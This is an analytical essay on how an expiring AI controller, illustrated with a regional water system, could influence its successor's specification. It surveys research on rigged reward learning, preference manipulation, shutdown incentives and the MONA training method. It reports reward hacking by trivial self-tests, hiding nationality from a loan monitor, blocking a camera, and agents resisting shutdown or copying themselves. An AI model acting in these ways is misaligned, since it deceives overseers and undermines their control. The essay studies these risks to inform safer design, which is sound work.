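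A conversation's effect on a succession could therefore depend heavily on its timing. One persuasive chat early in a twenty-year term would probably have little effect on the consultation at the end of the term, while the same chat during the consultation could have its full effect on the specification. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations over several years would sustain or increase the effect.

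Formal elicitation also differs from these experiments in ways that could make people easier or harder to persuade. The researchers told the AI models which position to argue for, whereas an elicitor is supposed to discover the stakeholder's own position. Participants rated a single proposal, but a stakeholder in the water region would have to choose quantities, such as how many days of low pressure she would accept for a deeper river, and then check a formal clause that expresses her answer. In doing so, she might notice that she had picked up an opinion only an hour earlier, or she might have that opinion written into the specification for the whole of the next term. The participants were paid volunteers who decided alone, while the representatives of farmers or households would have colleagues, opponents and more time.

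### Riggable and influenceable learning

A consultation is supposed to find out what people want, but if the policy in force can change the answer by its actions, the result partly reflects the policy's influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this distinction precisely for an agent that learns its reward function, the numerical measure of its success, while trying to maximise it. The paper treats a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given a complete history of actions and observations.

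They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with. Take any point *h* in the history, and let *R̄*(*H*) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that the process assigns after the complete history *H*. The process is unriggable if the sum

Σ P(*H* | *h*, policy) × *R̄*(*H*)

over all complete histories is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable.

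Uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires a fixed rule that says which reward functions are right in which environment, so that the agent only has to find out which environment it is in. For every reward function *R* and complete history *H*,

P(*R* | *H*) = Σ P(*R* | environment) × P(environment | *H*)

where the sum runs over the possible environments. The agent's actions may produce evidence about the environment, but they can't alter the rule.

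Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect honest evidence to shift its beliefs in a direction it chose beforehand. The converse is not always true, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined on a large enough set of environments, with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best behaviour.

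Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her goal. Success comes more easily to bankers, so the banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1. The rule for learning is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about her parents:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
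|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, equally likely on either career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If her parents agree, she learns the same fact whichever one she asks. If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, she can't make "banker" more probable by choosing whom to ask. But in the world where her mother would say banker and her father doctor, her goal depends on whom she asks, so no fact about that world determines it.

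If she already knows how her parents disagree, she can pick her own goal. She asks her mother, because 10 is more than 1. She would do so even if asking her mother lost her 1 point under both reward functions, because the remaining 9 is still more than the 1 she would get by asking her father. She would learn nothing by asking, and the lost point would leave her worse off under both reward functions.

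A riggable process can also make an agent avoid a question. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid where each parent occupied a square, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them, because until it asked, it gave each career a weight of one half, and half of the banker's reward was worth more than all of the doctor's. It went straight to the money and scored 4.9 under those equal weights, but −0.1 under the doctor's reward, which either parent would have told it to use.

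Unriggability alone is not enough protection. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent gets the white pieces and the goal that White wins, or the black pieces and the goal that Black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the pieces, so that it meets either goal by losing. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

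Whether a consultation in the water region is riggable depends on how rationing is decided. Suppose that 70% of residents want larger reserves if there has been rationing in the past year, and 40% want them otherwise. If rationing happens in every drought and at no other time, and the chance of a drought is 30%, expected support is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49% under every policy. If the incumbent decides when to ration, it can set expected support anywhere from 40% to 70%, so the consultation is riggable. Being able to rig the consultation doesn't give the incumbent a motive to do so. The child gains from choosing an easy goal because she will pursue it herself, whereas the new specification will govern the successor. Even without a motive, the incumbent's ordinary decisions about rationing would help determine what the successor must do.

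Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Their remedy is to define the goal counterfactually. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write one itself. If the goal is instead the reward function that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, what the agent writes is no evidence about the goal. The equivalent for a succession is the specification that people would have given after a term under the baseline policy. Using that specification would remove the incumbent's influence, but it would also discard whatever people had learned by living under the incumbent. Whether that is a loss depends on which of their preferences ought to count.

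### Whose preferences should judge the change?

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step to collect rewards. In their model, an action can change both the world and the cognitive state *θ* of the person who evaluates it, and each *θ* has its own reward function *R*_θ. Influence is any departure from how the person's reward function would have developed under a policy that does nothing. Succession influence is defined the same way, but the comparison is with a working baseline instead of inaction.

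In their simplest example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Each showing is worth −100 by his original standard and +100 by his new one. No policy is best by both standards, so someone has to decide which one to use.

One answer is to value each moment as the person judges it at the time. This respects Bob's experience, but it makes converting him worthwhile from the third step onwards, when two gains of 100 outweigh one loss of 100. Another answer is to let Bob judge the whole sequence at the end. People often understand their interests better in hindsight, as when a household that resented its water meter comes to appreciate the lower bills. But Bob's final judgement would exclude his original objection, so a system would gain from converting him even in a single step.

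Bob's original preferences have not yet been influenced by the system, which is an advantage of using them. They can still lead to lock-in, because if Bob was already a believer when the system arrived, serving his original preferences means keeping him one. Serving original preferences can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that served Derek's original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

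The case against old preferences is even stronger for a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values change through cultural drift, generational turnover and sudden changes in the environment, while many alignment methods treat one set of values as a fixed target. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve values humanity no longer held. To keep up with changing values, it proposes an agent that periodically redefines its utility function, whether or not the current function favours the change, and expiring policies have the same rationale.

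Carroll and colleagues also consider using the preferences that a person would have developed without the AI system. This allows for ordinary growth but forgoes any improvement the system might bring, which would defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A stricter version forbids the system to alter the course of a person's preferences, and in most of their examples only inaction meets that requirement. Making the system ignore the future prevents slow manipulation but not clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. One could instead give priority to the preferences of an idealised self, such as a better-informed one, but somebody must then decide what counts as ideal.

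Their own proposal avoids choosing a judge by requiring that every reward function the person could come to have rate a policy at least as highly as inaction. The designers then pick a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on. For Bob, only inaction passes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls the criterion highly conservative and predicts that it would often recommend inaction in practice. In the water region, the criterion would instead be too permissive, because inaction is so poor there that almost any competent controller would pass by every resident's standard, including a controller that had reshaped the residents' tastes.

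The facts about a change may not show whether it deserves respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes two groups of participants whose moral decisions depended on fewer features of the scenarios in later sessions. An AI system should arguably follow their earlier judgements if they had stopped weighing all the information, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that, in their formal examples, an influence that looked like manipulation can look desirable when a different story is attached to the same numbers.

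The preferences that elicitors collect on the end date are both the final preferences of the old term and the initial preferences of the new one. They therefore include whatever influence the incumbent has had, and the successor serves them for a whole term. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not free people from lock-in, because people whose preferences a system has already changed may express the changed preferences again. Deriving a policy from scratch has the same weakness. It works better against changes that wear off, as most of the persuasion in the experiments did within months, because people who have returned to their earlier views can say so at the next end date.

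### Who takes part, and what they discuss

The specification also depends on whose preferences it combines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the current members of the group whose values count could decide by consensus who belongs to it next, which would let it include new kinds of beings over time. Anyone left out would then have no say in whether they are let back in.

An incumbent policy can change who votes without changing the voting rule. Dalrymple doesn't say how to set the weights in the stakeholders' vote on deployment. Suppose votes are weighted in proportion to water use, and farms use 45% of the water at the start of a term. The incumbent's reliable supply attracts new farms to the valley, and the farms' total share rises to 55%. The farms can now outvote everyone else combined, even if every resident votes as before. Giving all residents equal votes would weaken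 this effect but not remove it, because a water supply also affects where people live.

The agenda limits what the representatives can bargain over, and people tend to raise the problems they have noticed. If the incumbent has kept the taps running by slowly draining an aquifer, nobody may raise the issue, and the successor will then have no clause that protects the aquifer. A missing issue can also block agreement on the others. Households might accept lower water pressure at night in return for a cleaner river, but if only pressure is on the agenda, they would get nothing in return for accepting less of it.

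### Translating old preferences into a new world model

Even a clause that nobody wants to change must be rebased (translated into the new model's terms) when the world model changes, and the choice of translation can alter what the clause requires. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) studied this problem for an agent whose goal refers to states in a model it has since replaced.

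His method searches for a pair of functions between the old and new models. One matches each state of the new model with one or more states of the old one, with probabilities, and the other works in the opposite direction. A good pair lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about sensor readings and the effects of actions. The method scores candidates by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It then gives each new state the average value of the old states it matches.

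De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions until it discovers a fifth. The search began from random starting points and settled on several different translations. The best of ten runs matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor and divided the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions. This translation preserved the agent's goal, since the right-hand end was still worth 1 and everything else 0. If the goal had been to stand in the second position, the same translation would have made the new middle position worth about one half, even though nobody had expressed that preference.

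The choice of translation can decide whether the incumbent policy's behaviour complies with the specification. Suppose an old clause requires the river to be at least one metre deep, and the new model divides the river into two reaches of equal length. The incumbent has kept the upper reach at 1.4 metres and the lower one at 0.6. Its behaviour complies if the translated clause refers to the average depth, but not if it refers to each reach separately.

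De Blanc's method ignores the names of states and relies on the structure of the two models. An incumbent that has shaped the new model through its data could therefore affect the meaning of an old clause too. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. In the Open Agency Architecture, people could review each translated clause, but they would need to know that there was more than one way to translate it.

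### Bargaining from a shifted fallback

After the parties state their wishes, they still have to reach a compromise. Suppose an agreement would give farmers and townspeople 10 units of benefit to share. How they split it depends on their fallbacks, the payoffs each would get if the talks failed. John Nash's solution, the best known in bargaining theory, selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

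At first, each side has a fallback of 2, the farmers from their ponds and the town from its wells. If the farmers receive *x*, the solution maximises

(x − 2)(10 − x − 2)

The parties have 6 units to gain beyond their fallbacks. The product is largest when each gains 3, so each ends up with 5.

During its term, the incumbent fills new ponds above the farms and draws down the groundwater that feeds the town's wells. The fallbacks are now 4 for the farmers and 1 for the town. The expression to maximise becomes

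(x − 4)(10 − x − 1)

The two sides split the remaining 5 units equally. Each gains 2.5, which gives the farmers 6.5 and the town 3.5. The incumbent has moved 1.5 units from the town to the farmers without changing the total, what either side wants or the bargaining rule.

In general, the farmers receive 5 plus half the difference between the two fallbacks, so any shift in that difference changes their share by half as much. A different bargaining rule would not necessarily help. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, produces the same two divisions in this example.

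Dalrymple's post asks for a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution but does not fix the fallback point. Every division of the full 10 units is Pareto-optimal in this example, so that requirement alone can't decide between a 5–5 split and a 6.5–3.5 split. The designers could write fallbacks of 2 and 2 into the founding agreement, which would stop the incumbent from shifting them. But after twenty years those numbers might differ greatly from what each side could get on its own, and the farmers might reject an offer of 5. Using the parties' actual prospects on the end date would make agreement easier, but it would also let the incumbent influence the outcome.

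The designers might instead keep the incumbent in force whenever the talks fail, which would at least keep the water running. Each side's fallback would then be what it already gets under the incumbent. If the farmers get 6 units, the town gets 3, and 1 is wasted, the parties split the wasted unit and end up with 6.5 and 3.5. If the farmers get 7, the town gets 3, and nothing is wasted, neither side can gain unless the other loses, so they can only agree to the division they already have.

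## Does an end date remove the reason to influence what comes next?

An incumbent can shift a bargaining fallback or wear out a meter simply by supplying water. It has a reason to do such things on purpose only if a different successor would improve its own score. Designers who choose a time-bounded objective hope to rule this out. If a term lasts *T* hours and *r* is the reward in each hour, the objective is the expected value of

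r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Suppose two policies earn the same rewards up to hour *T*, but only one leaves behind a successor much like itself. Their scores are equal because the sum excludes rewards after *T*, so a search for the highest score gives no advantage to the policy that perpetuates itself.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a graphical criterion that makes the argument more general. In the graph, an arrow runs from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that quantity, to its reward. The successor takes office after *T*, and later events can't affect earlier ones, so no path leads through the successor's conduct to a reward in the sum.

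Expectations about the successor can still affect the incumbent's score, because people can act on them before *T*. If farmers expect the next controller to favour orchards, they may plant trees and use more water while the incumbent is in office. This gives the incumbent a reason to influence what people believe about its successor.

Anyone with a longer horizon can also create such a path deliberately. Suppose a property developer wants a permanent supply to a new estate and offers the water company cheap electricity this month if the controller starts serving the site. The electricity raises rewards before *T*, so a strictly time-bounded policy would take the deal, and its successor would take over a system that already supplies the estate. Similarly, a policy rewarded for copying human operators, who plan years ahead, will learn to act as if it also plans years ahead.

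### A timer instead of a button

A bounded sum gives a policy no reason either to keep running after *T* or to stop. Kolly and Segerie add a penalty for missing the deadline, which gives the policy a reason to stop and acts as a "shutdown timer".

If a policy's term lasts one week, or 168 hours, and its reward each hour is between 0 and 1, it can earn at most 168. The designers choose a multiplier of 100 and set the penalty for failing to stop at 100 × 168 = 16,800. A policy that fails to stop with probability *q* then scores at most 168 − 16,800*q*, which is negative if *q* is more than 1%. A policy that is certain to stop scores at least 0, so the best policy must stop with a probability of at least 99%. A multiplier of 1,000 would raise this to 99.9%. The proof assumes that at least one available policy is certain to stop.

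People decide when to press an AI system's shutdown button, so the system may have a reason to influence their decision. *The shutdown problem* explains that many goals give an agent a reason to prevent shutdown, because it can achieve them better by staying on. It might disable its off-switch or copy itself to new servers. Rewarding shutdown creates the opposite danger, that the agent will manipulate people into pressing the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argues that this proposal can overcome this problem.

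A timer avoids both dangers because the deadline arrives whatever the policy does. If the policy tampered with its own clock, it would run past the real deadline and incur the penalty.

The drawback of a timer is that it doesn't adjust when people want to stop the controller early. A policy that expects rewards until Sunday has a reason to resist being stopped on Wednesday. A short term limits how much resistance is worthwhile. Suppose the policy can give up one day's reward to rule out an early shutdown that would lose it the whole term's reward. In a one-week term, this is worthwhile only if the chance of such a shutdown is above one in seven, while in a twenty-year term the chance only has to be above about one in 7,300.

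### Steering and carelessness

Near the end of its term, the incumbent could keep its gain at 0.7 even though a small adjustment would work better, so that the record stays uninformative and a cautious derivation produces the same rule again. It would lose 1 unit of reward before *T*, but by its own measure, a successor that resembles it is worth 5 units after *T*. It could also overwrite old sensor logs to make room for more detailed forecasts. It would then gain 1 unit before *T* but destroy records worth 5 units to its successor.

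Let *w* be the objective's weight on outcomes after *T*. Steering the successor is worth −1 + 5*w*, and overwriting the logs is worth 1 − 5*w*.

| Weight on later outcomes | Value of steering | Value of overwriting the logs | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1 | Overwrites the logs |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Overwrites the logs |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Has no preference |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | Steers the successor |

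A strictly time-bounded policy gives later outcomes no weight. This removes its reason to steer what comes next, but also its reason to avoid careless damage, so it destroys the records. A policy that gives later outcomes a weight above 0.2 protects the records but steers. There is no weight at which the policy prefers to protect the records without steering.

Indifference to the successor keeps a policy from steering it only when steering would reduce what the policy earns before *T*. If holding the gain constant made no difference to those earnings, the policy might or might not do it, depending on how the search breaks ties. If it earned even 0.1 units more, the policy would do it for that reason alone, and the effect on the successor would be the same as if that effect had been the aim.

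The incumbent would be just as careless with the reservoirs. Water left in them at *T* adds nothing to a strictly bounded score. If the incumbent earns reward by running the water through turbines, it will lower the reservoirs as far as the specification permits. The specification limits the chance that a reservoir runs empty within the year, so a reservoir that is 3% full on New Year's Eve satisfies it.

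### How later outcomes get back into the score

Designers can correct this by giving the incumbent credit for the state of the region when it leaves. One unit of credit for each percentage point of water in the reservoirs would encourage it to save water without giving it a reason to interfere with its successor.

However, the value of stored water depends on how the next controller uses it, so engineers might calculate the credit by simulating the likely successor from the final state. If the incumbent receives half of what the simulated successor achieves by the incumbent's measure, the weight on later outcomes is 0.5, and steering becomes worthwhile again. Simulating a fixed reference controller instead would remove that incentive. But if the reference controller doesn't use the old logs, the credit will give them no value. The designers would then need a separate penalty for destroying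 the logs, and any penalty above 1 unit would make the policy decline both actions. Such penalties cover only the kinds of damage the designers have thought of.

Some specifications concern lasting outcomes. A water specification might require an aquifer to stay above a certain level until 2060. Kolly and Segerie explain that most requirements in the Open Agency Architecture are prohibitions, but some represent the "pivotal process" that the policy must carry out. This process is meant to end the acute risk period, and a policy that prevents catastrophe only until its own end date has not done that. If the policy's score includes a forecast of safety after *T*, the policy can raise its score by influencing whoever will be in control then. The designers could instead reward only intermediate steps that they expect to have lasting benefits, but the policy would then have no reason to make those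 benefits last.

The possibility of renewal can also extend a controller's horizon. Suppose stakeholders keep a controller for another term if they like its results, and a further term is worth 10 units of reward to it. Giving up 1 unit to raise the chance of renewal from 50% to 70% adds 2 units of expected reward from the next term. The incentive disappears if the objective excludes rewards from the renewed term. Training must exclude them too, so that success in one term never reinforces behaviour from the previous term. This is hard because learners trained on separate episodes sometimes still act on incentives that span several episodes.

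Even the shutdown timer gives the policy a reason to influence what happens after the deadline. With a penalty of 16,800, a 0.1% chance that the shutdown will fail carries an expected penalty of 16.8 units, a tenth of the most the policy can earn in a week. The policy would give up nearly that much reward to remove the risk, perhaps by leaving behind a program that keeps checking that the policy is off. The timer doesn't limit how long that program runs. If the designers raise the multiplier from 100 to 10,000 to get a firmer guarantee, the expected penalty from the same 0.1% chance rises to 1,680 units, which makes the motive to leave something behind a hundred times stronger.

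A water controller can't just switch off, so its designers would also have to define a graceful stop. Suppose they penalize the incumbent 50 units if the pressure becomes unstable during the successor's first hour. This happens 10% of the time with a very different successor and 2% of the time with a near copy of the incumbent. A near copy therefore reduces the incumbent's expected penalty by 4 units, more than the 1 unit it loses by steering. The designers could avoid creating this incentive by judging the handover only on the state of the system at *T*, such as whether the valves are in standard positions and the current readings are available.

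### When the trained policy has a different goal

Training doesn't guarantee that the policy will pursue exactly the objective its designers wrote, which has been the assumption so far. It reinforces behaviour that earns reward, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. One policy might give no weight to anything after *T*, while another might aim to keep the water pressure steady forever. If opportunities to steer the successor arise in training, the second policy will give up reward to take them, so training will tend to correct it. If none arise, both policies receive the same rewards.

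In a post about their training method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe a related danger. An agent might reason about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to them, even though its training gave it no incentive to do so. They don't think this will necessarily happen, but they consider it a reasonable concern.

In the Open Agency Architecture, verification covers everything the policy does in the world model, so the proof holds whatever goal the policy has learned. If the world model includes the sensor logs and the specification forbids overwriting them, a policy that overwrites them fails verification, whether it does so out of malice, through carelessness or to influence its successor.

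But the proof covers only the period the designers modelled. A policy proven to keep every reservoir from running empty this year could still make a shortage likely next January. To extend the guarantee, the designers would have to model the next term, including a successor that hasn't been derived yet and wishes nobody has expressed. They could use a very wide credal set to allow for every possible successor, but then few policies would pass.

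Checking for particular actions before *T* is more practical, but it works better for deleting a file, which is easy to define and forbid, than for holding the gain at 0.7. Holding the gain there is normal operation, and it influences the successor only because of what the modellers fail to learn. A rule against it would have to require experiments.

The length of the term also matters. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding requirements that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until a better solution was available. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, because the policy would have great influence throughout that time.

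### Training without long-term rewards

Designers want a policy that protects the records without trying to choose its successor, but no single weight on the future achieves this. They could instead let an overseer decide which future effects count. Farquhar and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, developed a training method that does this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

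Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the total of all the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts each action to raise only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If the overseer subtracts 5 units for destroying the logs, the action is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the policy declines it. Steering is worth −1 plus whatever approval it earns, so the policy declines that too unless the overseer favours it. The overseer must predict the damage, however. If it values the logs at only half a unit, the policy will still overwrite them.

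MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. By the criterion of arrows and paths, an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control the present state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but no later states or rewards. The agent could therefore target the overseer. Each action also resembles a very short term of office, with the agent at the next step as the successor. The analogy is imperfect because the same trained network acts at every step, whereas people derive an expiring policy's successor afresh.

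Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same feedback at each step but differed in whether later rewards could affect earlier actions.

The first environment resembles the case of a policy that influences its successor's specification. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. On average across ten training runs of each method, MONA produced lower scores on the model's own tests but better code according to separate, high-quality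 tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways.

In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

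MONA reached roughly that level. The ordinarily trained model exceeded it and scored almost perfectly, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe otherwise identical applicants more negatively if they were English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The monitor probably did little to cause the concealment, because the model still hid nationality in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

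The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with a box could push in both boxes and score twice. MONA's agent learned to push in one box, while ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera. MONA also corrected an agent that already blocked the camera every time, so it can undo this behavior as well as prevent it.

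In this environment, the researchers could also vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more common, but they also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's estimates were poor. Measured in steps, even a one-week term is long. A controller that acts hourly takes 168 steps in a week, so it can prepare something on Monday that benefits it on Friday, and an end date on Sunday does nothing to discourage this.

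### What approval must leave out, and what it costs

MONA's benefits depend on how the overseer forms its approval. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on results. A fixed copy of a model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent again made hidden use of nationality. It no longer coordinated with its future self, but it learned to write summaries that steered the fixed model.

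Engineers who set an incumbent's end-of-term credit by simulating its successor give it the same incentive to leave behind whatever will steer the successor towards a high score. MONA works only if the overseer judges in advance how useful an action seems, without checking what it leads to. In a succession, reviewers would have to assess the incumbent's effects on records and reservoirs by prediction, even when a realistic simulation was available.

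Single-step hacking remains possible. In the coding environment, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough that no single action can do unacceptable harm. Overwriting the only copy of a water region's logs could be too large a step, since one command might destroy them all.

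MONA's main drawback is that it can perform worse, because it doesn't reward a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would have struggled to find it. With a perfect overseer, MONA would find the best possible policy, and with approval based on an expert's expected results, it would do at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA with much more capable systems in mind, and for the AI systems of early 2025 they recommended better monitoring instead.

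They also caution that a shorter horizon does not guarantee safer behaviour. A short-sighted agent can take the first step of a long-term hack because that step happens to look good immediately. A longer horizon also does not always improve performance. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent looking one step ahead earns 91, and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91.

A later preprint, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), examined what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. It used the camera environment and took the original results from data the Google DeepMind team had released. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with a perfect overseer led to no camera-blocking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

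Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with two classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and used the difference between them as the approval. The best such agent never blocked the camera, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that usually fails at the task may not have learned enough to exploit its overseer's mistakes, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that a trained overseer would be safe with a more capable agent.

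## Can repeated re-derivation favour policies that perpetuate themselves?

A policy with a strictly time-bounded objective will not give up reward to shape its successor. Policies that happen to make their successors resemble them could still become common, much as plants with hooked seeds spread without planning to. This only requires some step in the succession to favour policies that perpetuate themselves. For example, engineers might copy the controllers that scored best, or each derivation might rely on data that make the previous policy look right.

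### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues' work on auto-induced distributional shift was the first to study how copying can reveal an incentive that training had kept hidden. Their running example is a news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, since it will look more accurate once people with unpredictable tastes have left. Krueger and colleagues call the second method a form of cheating. The designers specified accuracy as the goal but didn't specify which means were acceptable.

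They distinguish three properties of an incentive. It is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. A recommender trained only to get the next click has a present but hidden incentive to drive people away. A new training method could reveal the incentive even if the designers kept the same performance measure. The recommender might still not pursue it, perhaps because it can't work out which articles drive people away.

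A learner can still show a behaviour by accident when the incentive for it is hidden. It is also hard to confirm that an incentive is hidden, because a learner that behaves well may be too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" simple enough that they could expect any learner to pursue a revealed incentive.

### The two unit tests

In the supervised-learning test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero. B always has variance 1. A has variance σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for B was above 0.5, in which case A is exactly zero. The learner's loss is its squared error, so the best prediction for any single step is 0 for both numbers. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes σ² from the next one. If σ² is 1, a learner that always does this has an average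 loss of about 1.25 a step instead of 2. It fails the test because it lowers its loss by making the task easier instead of predicting well.

In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

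Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward at the current step. But an agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0, so after 100 steps the defector ends up 50 units behind. The training method counts only the current reward, so the agent is supposed to defect, and it fails if it cooperates more often than it defects. Cooperation represents giving something up now to improve later conditions, which a short-sighted learner should have no reason to do.

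Learners given ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Training within each learner is the inner loop, and the copying is the outer loop. Learners in large populations often failed both tests, and they failed more often when the copying was more frequent.

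Suppose the copying happens every ten steps and depends on the reward at the tenth. A learner that has cooperated throughout scores 0 on that step, and one that has defected throughout scores −1/2. The copying therefore spreads cooperation, although the inner loop pushes every learner towards defection. *Scheming AIs* (2023) illustrates such an outer loop with 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft. The designers then keep the agent that did best in the final game. This selection favours anything an agent did in the first 99 games that helped it in the last.

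Copying after every step also produced cooperation, even though the score then covers no more time than the inner loop does. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defection. The defector earns 1/2, and its policy replaces another agent's. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it has just defected. If we continue the example under the same rules, both defectors come to earn less than the cooperators, the cooperators replace them, and all five agents are cooperating again by the sixth step. An agent's current policy is a clue to what it did on the previous step, so selection on current reward also picks up the benefits of past cooperation.

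Two further experiments separated these explanations. When the outer loop directly maximised the total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one step. But Q-learning produced some cooperation even without an outer loop. This method keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move usually gets −1/2 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. Whenever defection has the higher average, the agent repeats it, which lowers that average until it falls to cooperation's.

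In three of five Q-learning runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, ten failed, and the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The result is fragile because the researchers had to give the agent an invented memory of a bad outcome from defecting and start it as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of initialisation, it always learned to defect.

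Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through copies of the environment, usually moving after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the score of the next learner to arrive instead of its own. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time. With only ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

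### The simulated recommender

The unit tests have no users and almost no data, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers become more interested in the type of article at the top, and their loyalty to the site rises or falls with that interest. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. In one condition, they replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. The other condition used the same random seeds but no copying.

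Readers in this simulation change whatever the recommender does, but copying made them change more. It improved accuracy faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. At equal accuracy, copying caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and went with less change below that. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive that copying reveals. If that holds more generally, a test on a weak controller is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave under the same rules.

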